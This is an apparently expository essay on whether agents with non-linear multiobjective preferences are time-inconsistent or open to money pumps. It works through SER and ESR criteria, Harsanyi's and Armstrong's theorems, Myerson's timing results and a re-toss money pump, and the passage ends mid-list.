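# Are agents with non-linear multiobjective preferences inconsistent over time and open to exploitation?

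## Several objectives, one decision: the ideas needed

In multiobjective decision-making, an agent has several goals but must choose one course of action. The goals usually conflict. A reservoir operator who stores more water for irrigation raises the risk of a flood, and a doctor who prescribes a stronger treatment accepts worse side effects. The simplest way to settle such conflicts is to maximise a weighted sum, in which a unit of each goal has a fixed value. But people often have preferences that a weighted sum cannot express, such as protecting whichever goal is doing worst, or keeping one goal above a floor whatever happens to the rest.

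Economists and philosophers have long suspected that preferences of this second kind are incoherent. An agent that holds them may abandon its plan halfway through, act badly unless it remembers what it has already received, or pay for something it could have had for free. Judging these charges requires some terms from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from numerical rewards by trial and error, and from the theory of choice over time.

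### From a commute to a return vector

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a traveller crossing a city who wants the trip to be quick, cheap, comfortable and reliable. A car may be faster and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more, and congestion makes it less reliable. If the traveller can put a fixed price on a minute, on comfort and on the risk of delay, she can combine the four goals into one and use ordinary optimisation. But if saving ten minutes matters little to her on a good day and a great deal when she is already late, the price she puts on a minute depends on how many have already passed, and fixed prices can't describe what she wants.

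The standard model of such problems is the multiobjective Markov decision process. In the version that Vamplew and Foale (2026) set out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, it has six parts:

- a set of states S (where the traveller is, and when)
- a set of actions A (board the train, hail a taxi)
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action
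- a distribution μ over starting states
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks later rewards
- a reward function **R**, which pays out a list of numbers at each step, one per objective

Only the last part differs from the ordinary single-objective model, where the reward is one number.

One run from start to finish is an episode, here one journey. Adding up the rewards along the way gives the return vector, the list of totals that the agent collects:

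G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A 40-minute trip that costs 6 euros has the return vector (−40, −6) on time and money. Both numbers are negative because the agent maximises. The worked examples below are short and leave out discounting, so their totals are plain sums.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, say that one policy Pareto-dominates another when its average return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Dominance weeds out plainly bad policies, but it cannot choose between the fast, dear car and the slow, cheap subway. For that the agent needs an aggregation function u, which turns a return vector into a single number or at least into a place in a ranking. (The literature also calls it a scalarisation function or a utility function.) Linear aggregation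 is the weighted sum u(g) = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ, with weights that never change. The common alternatives, written here for two objectives, are these:

| Rule | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | u(g) = min(g₁, g₂) | Only the worst-off objective counts |
| Product (Nash welfare) | u(g) = g₁ × g₂, or log g₁ + log g₂, for positive totals | Rewards balance: an extra unit helps most where the total is small |
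| Threshold | u(g) = g₁ if g₂ ≥ c, otherwise g₁ − M for a large penalty M | The second objective must reach the floor c; after that only the first matters |
| Lexicographic order | g ranks above h if g₁ > h₁, or if g₁ = h₁ and g₂ > h₂ | The second objective only breaks ties |

Unlike the minimum and the product, the lexicographic order cannot be represented by a single number when totals can vary continuously. Agents that use it also avoid the kind of exploitation that is possible with the minimum and the product.

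### Averaging first or scoring first

Chance adds a further decision, about when to apply u. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone who makes the same journey every day may want her goals to balance on average over many trips, or may want them to balance within each trip, and that the two aims call for different methods. Reinforcement learning has a name for each. Scalarised expected return (SER) averages the return vector over episodes and then applies u. Expected scalarised return (ESR) applies u to each episode's return vector and then averages the scores:

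SER = u(E[G])

ESR = E[u(G)]

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and latency. They illustrate ESR with a patient who will go through a treatment once, and for whom the average outcome over many patients is irrelevant. They add a third possibility, applying u to the reward at every step, which suits harms such as the force of a collision, where many light knocks do not add up to one heavy one. All three criteria favour the same policies when u is linear, but they can favour different ones when it is non-linear.

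The appendix to *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper that mainly presents a learning algorithm, illustrates the difference with a small example. An agent chooses once among three actions with return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and it may randomise. Its aggregation function is the logarithm of the product of the two returns.

| Choice | Average return | SER score | ESR score |
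|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Middle action | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Fair coin between first and third | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

Under SER, no mixture does better than the coin, because the two averages never sum to more than 10, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Under ESR, the coin doesn't help, because every episode still ends in (9, 1) or (1, 9), and each of those scores log 9. The ESR agent therefore takes the middle action. An agent with fixed weights never does. If its weights sum to one, the better extreme is always worth at least 5 and the middle is worth 4, so the agent picks whichever extreme its weights favour. If the weights are equal, the extremes tie, and any mixture of them is as good. The three agents choose differently from the same options, even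 though the SER and ESR agents have the same u.

The gap between SER and ESR also decides how each relates to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Take a gamble that yields the vector a with probability p and the vector b otherwise:

SER scores it u(pa + (1 − p)b), which for a curved u is generally not a straight line in p.

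ESR scores it p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b), which is always a straight line in p.

ESR is therefore ordinary expected utility, with whole return vectors as the outcomes. SER with a curved u can violate independence, one of the axioms of that theory. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options leave the preference between them unchanged. The three vectors above provide a counterexample. On its own, (4, 4) beats (9, 1) by log 16 to log 9. If each is mixed half and half with (1, 9), the first mixture averages (2.5, 6.5), with a product of 16.25, and the second averages (5, 5), with a product of 25, so the preference reverses. Under ESR the same mixtures score log 12 and log 9, so the preference stays the same.

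The reversal requires a rule under which the value of one objective relative to another changes with the totals, as it does under the minimum and the product. The cube of a weighted sum is also curved, but it ranks averages exactly as the weighted sum does, so it never produces the reversal.

A designer cannot always remove the difficulty by rewriting the rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal for a learning agent in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One way is to apply a function outside the expectation, as in SER, and they prove that such functions can express tasks that reward machines cannot. Reward machines are themselves more expressive than ordinary reward functions, because their rewards can depend on a finite record of what has happened.

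### Policies with and without a memory

A Markovian policy chooses actions based only on the current state. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every time step. In a single-objective problem with an unlimited horizon and discounted rewards, some optimal policy is always Markovian, stationary and free of randomness. The same is true under linear aggregation, because a weighted sum of the objectives' totals equals the total of the weighted sums at each step, so the objectives reduce to one reward.

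That guarantee does not hold for non-linear rules. Kim and colleagues alter their example by giving the agent a reward of (2, 0) before it chooses. The possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27. Under ESR, the third action is now best, whereas the second was best before. The state and the options are unchanged, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot choose the best action in both cases.

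Vamplew and Foale give an example in which an agent does worse if it cannot remember its earlier reward. The agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, arrives in the same state either way, and then chooses between a further (4, 0) and a further (0, 4). It scores each episode by the smaller of its two reward totals. If it remembers the first reward, it picks the other one, finishes with (4, 4) and scores 4 every time. If it does not, it picks wrongly in half the episodes, scores 0 in those, and averages 2, even if it randomises its choice. The usual remedy is to let the policy depend on the augmented state, which is the current state plus the reward accrued so far on each objective.

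Stationarity can fail for a different reason. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which a single state offers three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Over two steps, an agent that takes the first action and then the second collects (3, 3), while one that takes the third action twice collects (2, 2). To alternate, the agent only needs to know which step it is on. Choosing between the first two actions by a coin toss at each step also averages (3, 3), which is good enough under SER. It is not good enough under ESR with the minimum rule, because half of all two-step episodes then end at (6, 0) or (0, 6).

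### Making a plan and arriving at it

A clock and a record of past rewards do not cure every problem. Trouble of another kind can appear when an agent plans a choice in advance and then has to make it. Consider an SER agent that uses the minimum rule and faces this short decision tree:

- It can stop at once and receive (4.5, 4.5) for certain.
- Or it can toss a fair coin. After heads it chooses between (9, 1) and (4, 4). After tails it chooses between (1, 9) and (4, 4).

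At the start, the agent's best plan is to toss the coin and take (9, 1) on heads or (1, 9) on tails. The average is (5, 5), which scores 5. Stopping scores 4.5, and tossing with the intention of taking (4, 4) either way scores 4. But if the coin lands heads, (9, 1) scores 1 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the agent no longer prefers what it planned. The aggregation function hasn't changed, but the agent is no longer averaging (9, 1) with the (1, 9) it would have taken on tails.

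The reversal violates dynamic consistency, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) defines as the property that, at every point of choice, continuing as originally planned still looks optimal to the decision maker. The reversal also depends on separability, which requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen and to ignore branches that chance or earlier choices have ruled out. An agent that applies its rule afresh after heads satisfies separability but violates dynamic consistency. Expected utility maximisers satisfy both if they update their probabilities in the standard way. The score of a whole plan is then a weighted average of the scores of its branches, so whatever is best within a branch is also best for the plan. In this tree, for example, an ESR agent with the minimum rule scores the lopsided plan at 1 from the start, so it never adopts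 that plan and stops with 4.5.

The SER agent's outcome depends on how it handles the conflict it can expect with its later self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes three approaches.

A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now, then re-plans at each step. It tosses the coin, aiming for a value of 5, but then takes (4, 4) whichever way the coin lands. Stopping would have given it (4.5, 4.5).

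A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and plans accordingly. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to change his mind and has himself tied to the mast. In the coin case, the sophisticated agent foresees that it would take (4, 4), so it values the toss at 4 and stops with 4.5.

A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out. It tosses the coin, then takes (9, 1) after heads or (1, 9) after tails, for an average of (5, 5). After heads, this means accepting an option it would score at 1 if it looked only forward, even though an option scoring 4 is available. It is disputed whether a rational agent can or should do that. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that choosing against one's present preferences makes sense on the usual reading of a decision tree.

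The naive agent has followed a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan is better on at least one objective and at least as good on the rest. Whether the sophisticated agent has done so too depends on how the plans are compared. Its average payoff of (4.5, 4.5) is lower than the resolute plan's (5, 5) on both objectives, and an SER agent cares about averages. But its plan is not dominated outcome by outcome, because the resolute plan leaves one objective at 1 in every episode. Jaffray uses this stricter test, which counts a strategy as dominated only if another does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case. Foresight does not fully protect an agent even by that test, since Jaffray gives an example in which a sophisticated agent with a different non-standard rule picks a strictly dominated strategy.

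### Paying for nothing

A money pump produces such losses through a series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In the textbook case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and 100 dollars, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends with the computer he started with and 97 dollars.

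An agent that scores every option with a single number cannot have circular preferences like Alex's, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. This is true whether the score is a minimum, a product or a weighted sum, and under both SER and ESR. A money pump against a non-linear agent therefore has to exploit a ranking that changes as events unfold, as the ranking did when the coin came up heads.

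### Three separate questions

Three questions apply to any agent with a non-linear rule. Does it change its mind, meaning that it reaches a planned choice and no longer prefers what it planned? Does it need memory, meaning that its best action depends on rewards it has already received? Can others exploit it with offers that leave it with less than it could have kept?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. An ESR agent with the log-product rule needs memory, as the (2, 0) example shows. Given that memory, it keeps to its plans and, as an expected utility maximiser, is safe from money pumps. Without memory, it plans on the third action, forgets the (2, 0), and switches to the middle action when it reaches the choice. A record of past rewards prevents this apparent change of mind, but it does not help the SER agent in the coin tree. Whether the coin shows heads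 or tails, that agent has accrued (0, 0) when it chooses, and it would have to take into account a reward on the side that did not come up.

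## The case for fixed weights

If its objectives share one discount rate and one set of beliefs, an agent with fixed weights sticks to its plans, needs no record of past rewards and never gives something up for nothing. Several theorems suggest that it would be a mistake to give up these advantages to pursue a goal that a weighted sum cannot express. If their premises hold, an agent without fixed weights either violates an axiom of rational choice under risk or passes up a policy that would have served its objectives better.

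### Harsanyi's theorem

The oldest of these results comes from welfare economics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how an impartial observer should rank social policies with uncertain results. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the core of his answer with three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
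- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer (Pareto indifference).

Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the people's utility functions and W the observer's. Then there are constants such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The weights can have any sign. To guarantee positive weights, we must also assume that the observer prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody disprefers it. The weights need not be unique, since two people with identical preferences can split their combined weight in any proportion. If we replace the people with objectives and the observer with the agent, the theorem becomes an argument for fixed weights.

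Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. A fair coin will decide what they get, under one of two schemes:

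- Together: heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut.
- Apart: heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple under both schemes, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which scheme applies, so by Pareto indifference the observer doesn't either. The observer maximises expected utility, and two coconuts score 0, so

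½W(apple, strawberry) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the observer must share her indifference, so W(apple, coconut) equals wa, where the constant w is the value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning gives a constant v for Bob, so the pair is worth wa + vs, with w and v as the weights.

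The proof's premises rule out caring whether good results arrive together or apart, as many non-linear agents do. For example, an agent using the minimum rule might compare two coin tosses, one between (4, 4) and (0, 0) and the other between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each objective averages 2 in both. An ESR agent scores the first toss at 2 and the second at 0, so it violates Pareto indifference. An SER agent scores both at 2 and respects Pareto indifference, but it violates independence and so fails the premise about the observer. Harsanyi's critics divide in much the same way. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, some accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but deny it for gambles, while others reject independence.

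The theorem also concerns utilities, which need not be proportional to the amounts that people receive. Amartya Sen raised this objection to Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. If utility is the square root of well-being, as in one of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's examples, then five units each for two people is better than ten for one and none for the other, even though the totals are equal. The same distinction applies to the ESR agent with the log-product rule, which maximises the expected value of log g₁ + log g₂, an equally weighted sum of two utilities. If each objective's utility is the logarithm of its total, this agent satisfies every premise of Harsanyi's theorem, yet its rule is not linear in the return vector. The theorem implies linear aggregation only with the further assumption that each objective is risk-neutral, meaning that a sure amount is exactly as good as an even chance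 of double or nothing. The minimum rule cannot satisfy the premises in this way under ESR, because no pair of separate utilities adds up to a minimum.

### Armstrong's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that the whole agent maximises expected utility, which a defender of SER denies. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, does not rely on that assumption. In *A fungibility theorem*, the LessWrong contributor Nisan (2013) restated Armstrong's theorem for a single person with several conflicting values.

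Let vᵢ(p) be the expected amount of objective i under policy p. The theorem requires that policies can be mixed: for any policies p and q and any probability α, some policy must yield αvᵢ(p) + (1 − α)vᵢ(q) on every objective. An agent that can randomise between p and q at the start meets this condition. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

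c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ

for some non-negative constants, not all zero.

With two objectives, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its average return on one objective on the horizontal axis and its average return on the other on the vertical axis. The agent can mix any two policies, so every point on the line segment between them is also available. The available points therefore form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Let x be a Pareto-optimal point on the region's edge. The points that beat x on both objectives form a quadrant above and to the right of x, and none of them is available. Since the quadrant is also convex and doesn't overlap the region, the separating hyperplane theorem implies that a straight line separates the two.

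That line passes through x. It cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant, so it must slope downwards or be horizontal or vertical. Along any such line, some weighted sum with non-negative weights is constant. All the available policies lie on the line or on the side away from the quadrant, so none has a higher weighted sum than x. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane.

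The mixing condition is essential. If the options are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) and the agent cannot randomise, (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal even though no weights select it. If the agent can randomise, choosing (9, 1) and (1, 9) with equal probability gives an expected outcome of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4).

Nisan interprets the weights as prices. If no set of weights fits an agent's policy, the policy is not Pareto-optimal, so some other policy gives more of one objective without giving less of any other. A person who pays 50 dollars to save an hour in one part of life but refuses to pay 10 dollars to save an hour in another could save the same amount of time for 40 dollars less. Using the same price for an hour everywhere prevents this waste.

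The argument assumes that a higher expected return on every objective is always better. A commenter on Nisan's post gave a counterexample. A person with f units of food and w units of water survives for 0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w) days, and must choose between 1,000 units of one resource with none of the other and 100 units of each. With any weighted sum, 1,000 units of the more heavily weighted resource scores higher than 100 of each, but the person dies after one day instead of living for just over 100. A coin toss between 1,000 of food and 1,000 of water averages 500 of each, so it dominates 100 of each in expectation, but the person still dies after one day whichever way the coin lands.

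Nisan replied that food and water do not meet the theorem's conditions, because an agent must want to maximise the expected amount of each value whenever its choice leaves the expected amounts of the others unchanged. Someone with 3 units of water and no food would rather have 3 units of food for certain than a 50% chance of 7 units and otherwise none, even though the gamble averages 3.5. This reply defends the theorem but also limits which agents it covers. An ESR agent with the minimum rule treats its objectives as this person treats food and water, so it has no reason to accept the condition. An SER agent judges policies only by their average returns, so the argument applies to it in full.

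### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

A rule that favours balance can give different answers depending on when the agent applies it. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this into another argument for weights. Myerson considers rules that pick a point from any convex set of available payoffs. Suppose that the set will be S with probability λ and T otherwise. The agent can wait to see which set it faces and then apply its rule f, or it can decide in advance what to take in each case. Deciding in advance amounts to choosing from the averaged set λS + (1 − λ)T. The rule is linear if the timing makes no difference to expected payoffs:

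f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

Myerson proved that any linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal points is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a fixed weighted sum. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the two-person rules that meet both conditions are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way. Such rules can therefore favour balance, but only between options with equal weighted sums.

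A non-linear rule can lower everyone's expected payoff if the decision maker applies it to each choice as it arises. A comment on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI should combine people's preferences, gives an example with two people and three outcomes, worth (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The decision maker has an equal chance of having to choose between (0, 4) and (1, 1) or between (1, 1) and (4, 0). The minimum rule, which maximises the payoff of the worse-off person, picks (1, 1) in either case, so each person expects 1. Maximising the sum picks (0, 4) in the first case and (4, 0) in the second, so each person expects 2. The minimum rule would recommend this same plan if the decision maker applied it to expected payoffs beforehand.

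Failing Myerson's test is not the same as being inconsistent over time, however. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, separates the two with an example of a two-person society that faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Once it has adopted a particular protection programme, it has these options:

| Event | With equalising transfers | Without them |
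|---|---|---|
| No disaster | (500, 500) | (500, 1,000) |
| Disaster | (500, 500) | (1,000, 400) |

If the society compares expected payoffs, the plan without transfers in either event is best by both the sum and the minimum, with average payoffs of (525, 970). After a disaster, (1,000, 400) still has the higher sum, but (500, 500) has the higher minimum, so an egalitarian society abandons its plan. If the society instead uses ESR, applying the minimum to each outcome before averaging, the plan without transfers scores 495 and the plan to make transfers after a disaster scores 500. The society chooses the second plan and keeps to it when disaster comes. It is consistent over time, but it fails Myerson's test because its evaluations before and after the event still differ. Anyone who wants only consistency can therefore reject linearity as too strong a requirement.

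Myerson's second theorem allows more room for balance than his first. It replaces linearity with concavity, under which planning ahead is never worse for anyone than waiting. It also requires that removing unchosen options leave the choice unchanged. The Pareto-optimal rules that meet both conditions are either utilitarian or egalitarian. Prettenthaler doubts that committed egalitarians would welcome this result, because it has them prefer a coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) to a certain (4, 4), even though the toss always leaves someone with nothing.

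Bommier and Zuber (2009), in *The Pareto Principle of Optimal Inequality*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on expected utility. They consider observers who respect unanimous preferences over gambles, keep their plans, and ignore what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. If there is some uncertainty and either person could turn out to be better off, two such observers whose attitudes to inequality are comparable must have the same preferences, at least after the initial period. The paper's intuition starts from identical people who all want to take the same gamble. An observer who respects their wishes must approve the gamble whether one draw settles everyone's outcome or each person has a separate draw, even though only separate draws create inequality.

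A fixed weighted sum meets all three requirements, but an agent more averse to imbalance must break one of them. The ESR agent with the minimum rule violates unanimity over gambles. The SER agent either abandons its plans or lets outcomes that did not happen influence its choice.

### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the reinforcement-learning counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. They define a multiobjective task by a rule that takes the expected return on each of k reward functions and ranks all policies. The task is expressible as an ordinary reward if some function R(s, a), which pays one number for each state and action, ranks the policies in the same order. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor must stay as they were. Their Theorem 1 is that whenever such a reward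 exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

Four corollaries show how much this excludes:

- Lexicographic order is inexpressible if at least two of the rewards are neither trivial (equal for all policies), equivalent nor opposite.
- The minimum is inexpressible unless one objective has the lowest expected return, or ties for it, under every policy.
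- Counting how many objectives reach their thresholds is inexpressible if some policies reach a given threshold and others miss it.
- Maximising one objective subject to a floor on another is inexpressible unless the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the floor, or every policy meets it.

Harsanyi's own proof does not cover these cases. It assumed that any result for one person can occur with any result for another, but he did not state this assumption until 1992. The philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed out the gap in 1983. An agent in a particular environment often cannot bring about every combination, and it may face infinitely many possible histories. Skalse and Abate's proof requires only the probability distributions that some policy can produce.

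Their conclusion depends on what they count as expressing a task. They require the reward to reproduce the task's whole ranking of policies. A learning algorithm in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies it does find. The question would be trivial if the reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, because they show that some reward does so for any stationary policy that does not randomise. They also hold the state space fixed, which rules out adding past rewards to the state.

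Their theorem and Armstrong's can both be true because an agent's best policy can be optimal under fixed weights that rank other policies differently than the agent does. For example, an SER agent with the minimum rule and the options (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) does best by tossing a fair coin between the extremes, and this policy is also optimal under equal weights. But equal weights rank (9, 1) above (4, 4), by 10 to 8, while the minimum rule ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), by 4 to 1.

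Skalse and Abate present their result as a limitation of ordinary rewards, and it gives an agent no independent reason to prefer fixed weights. In practice, it means that a designer who writes a single Markovian reward for several goals fixes the goals' relative weights, intentionally or not.

### Do the weights have to come first?

Nisan claims that for any good policy there are some weights that fit it, and concludes that an agent should choose weights and maximise. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected to this inference in the comments, because a decision procedure must work for many different sets of options, and the weights that fit its choices may vary from one set of options to another. Dai gave as examples two standard rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. One, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an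 agreement.

Suppose a reservoir operator applies the Nash rule to power and irrigation, measuring gains from (0, 0). In a dry year it can have (10, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture of the two. In a wet year it can have (20, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture. The Nash rule picks (5, 5) in the dry year and (10, 5) in the wet year, and both choices are Pareto-optimal. The first choice maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and the second only if a unit of irrigation counts twice as much as a unit of power, so no fixed pair of weights fits both.

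Nisan replied that the operator should assess its whole procedure against its prior, the probabilities it assigns in advance to the situations it may face. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the Nash rule averages (7.5, 5). The operator could instead devote dry years to irrigation and wet years to power, which averages (10, 5), with more power and the same irrigation. This works better because each unit of irrigation means giving up one unit of power in a dry year but two in a wet year. Once the operator compares complete policies under one prior, Armstrong's theorem applies again, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights.

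Dai accepted this but denied that it settles the matter. The operator can apply the Nash rule once, to expected returns over the whole prior, and will then choose a Pareto-optimal policy. With a 90 per cent chance of a dry year it plans for (5.5, 5.5), which is consistent with equal weights, but with a 10 per cent chance it plans for (10, 5), which is consistent only with giving irrigation double weight. The procedure is Pareto-optimal under every prior, yet no single weighted sum reproduces it. Dai conceded that an agent has only one prior at a time, but the point is about what the agent should compute, and Pareto optimality alone gives it no reason to replace the Nash rule with a weighted sum.

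The theorem also doesn't help the agent choose the weights. The agent could find them by solving the bargaining problem and reading off the slope of the frontier at the solution, but by then it has already made its decision. Nisan agreed that a policy can maximise a weighted sum without the agent calculating one. A comment on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* compares the mistake of assuming otherwise to saying that any computation whose output is a whole number above 1 is really a multiplication of primes.

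Even once an agent has its weights, they sometimes do not determine its choice. In another comment on that post, one party wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they instead build an AI to act for both, a fair coin toss between the two results would leave each better off than fighting. Under equal weights, the toss scores no higher than certain paperclips or certain staples, so the AI has no reason to toss the coin. Under unequal weights, the AI gives the universe to one side. An AI that strictly prefers the toss violates independence, and the simplest money pump against such agents exploits that preference. The parties could toss a coin to decide whose weights to build in, but then the fairness comes from their bargain, and the weights only implement the result.

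A guarantee of Pareto optimality is also less useful than it sounds. Another critic of Nisan's argument imagines ten values and three outcomes. The first outcome scores 100 on one value and 0 on each of the other nine. The second scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on each of the others, and the third scores 99.98 and 45. The second dominates the third, and the first is Pareto-optimal, yet almost anyone would choose the third over the first. An agent with badly chosen weights may therefore do worse than an agent that follows a non-linear rule and sometimes picks a slightly dominated option.

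The remaining argument for fixed weights is conditional and is strongest for SER agents. If an agent cares only about expected returns, can randomise, and chooses one policy for every situation it may face, it loses nothing by following some fixed set of weights from that point on. If it sticks to a Pareto-optimal plan, it is already making choices that such weights would justify. But the weights depend on what the agent believes when it plans. In an addendum prompted by Dai and other commenters, Nisan acknowledged that a policy that looks Pareto-dominant today may not have looked so yesterday, and that it is unclear whether an agent should choose its weights using its present beliefs or its earlier ones.

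## How a non-linear agent can be made to pay

An SER agent that picks a Pareto-optimal plan and carries it out loses nothing by having a non-linear rule. It can lose if it applies the rule again after some of the uncertainty is resolved, because it may then pay for a change it would have rejected at the start. What it loses depends on whether it re-plans at each step, looks ahead or keeps to its plan.

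### Paying for another toss

Suppose an SER agent uses the minimum rule and holds a ticket on a fair coin. Heads gives (10, 0) and tails gives (0, 10). The ticket's expected return is (5, 5), which scores 5, while either prize alone scores 0.

The coin lands heads, and a trader offers to toss it again for a fee of 1 unit of each objective. The new toss would end at (9, −1) or (−1, 9), which averages (4, 4). The agent pays because this average scores 4 and its present prize scores 0. Either way the coin lands, the agent then holds a prize that scores −1, and one more toss would average (3, 3). After k fees, its prize scores −k and another toss would score 4 − k after the fee. The gap is always 4, so a naive agent pays at every offer.

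After N offers, the agent's average return is (5 − N, 5 − N). Once N passes 10, the agent has less of both objectives than the first toss gave it, whatever the later tosses give. The two prizes are worth the same to a trader who values the objectives equally, so he makes 2 units on every toss without risk.

A sophisticated agent that knows there will be N offers works backwards from the last one, which it foresees accepting whatever it holds by then. Accepting an earlier offer would only add a fee, since it is going to pay for a toss at the end anyway. It therefore accepts only the last offer and averages (4, 4), although it could have had (5, 5) by refusing that one too.

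A resolute agent plans at the start to keep whichever prize the coin toss selects, so it pays nothing. An ESR agent with the minimum rule doesn't want another toss either, because it scores both original prizes at 0 and both prizes from a new toss at −1.

The sophisticated agent exchanges one fair coin for another on which every prize is 1 unit smaller on both objectives. This loss is real, but it does not show up in every episode. For example, the extra toss may turn (10, 0) into (−1, 9), which is better on the second objective.

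### From changed plans to the independence axiom

The re-toss works because the agent's ranking of a prize depends on whether the other prize is still possible. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa based a general argument for independence on this kind of change in ranking. Lotito works through the argument in detail in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize Q. A white ball gives the agent a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 it draws a ball, and at 9:05, if the ball is white, it chooses.

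Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on what Q was, and whether the announcement at 8:55 should differ from that choice. Anyone who answers no to both must make the same announcement for every Q, as independence requires.

Many people's preferences do not fit those answers. If Q is $1 million, announcing the safe option guarantees $1 million, and most people prefer that to a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. If Q is nothing, the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the second. This pair of preferences is known as the Allais paradox.

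The SER agent with the minimum rule behaves similarly. Suppose it must announce whether it will take (10, 0) or (4, 4) if a coin lands heads. If tails pays (0, 10), it announces (10, 0), because that plan averages (5, 5) and the alternative averages (2, 7). If tails pays (10, 0), it announces (4, 4), because that plan averages (7, 2), which has a higher minimum than the alternative's average of (10, 0). But once the coin lands heads, it takes (4, 4) in both cases.

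The economist Peter Hammond extended the argument from one urn to all finite decision trees. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he asks which preferences can guide an agent through every such tree without leading to results it could have known it would regret. Regret due only to bad luck doesn't count. In an example of predictable regret from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man ordering a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks trifling, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences pass the test only if they are complete, transitive, and consistent with both independence and a related condition for cases where the probabilities are unknown.

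In the coin example, the route to independence has three steps:

- Choosing before the toss what to take on heads, and choosing after it, can lead to exactly the same results. The agent should therefore choose the same thing at both times.
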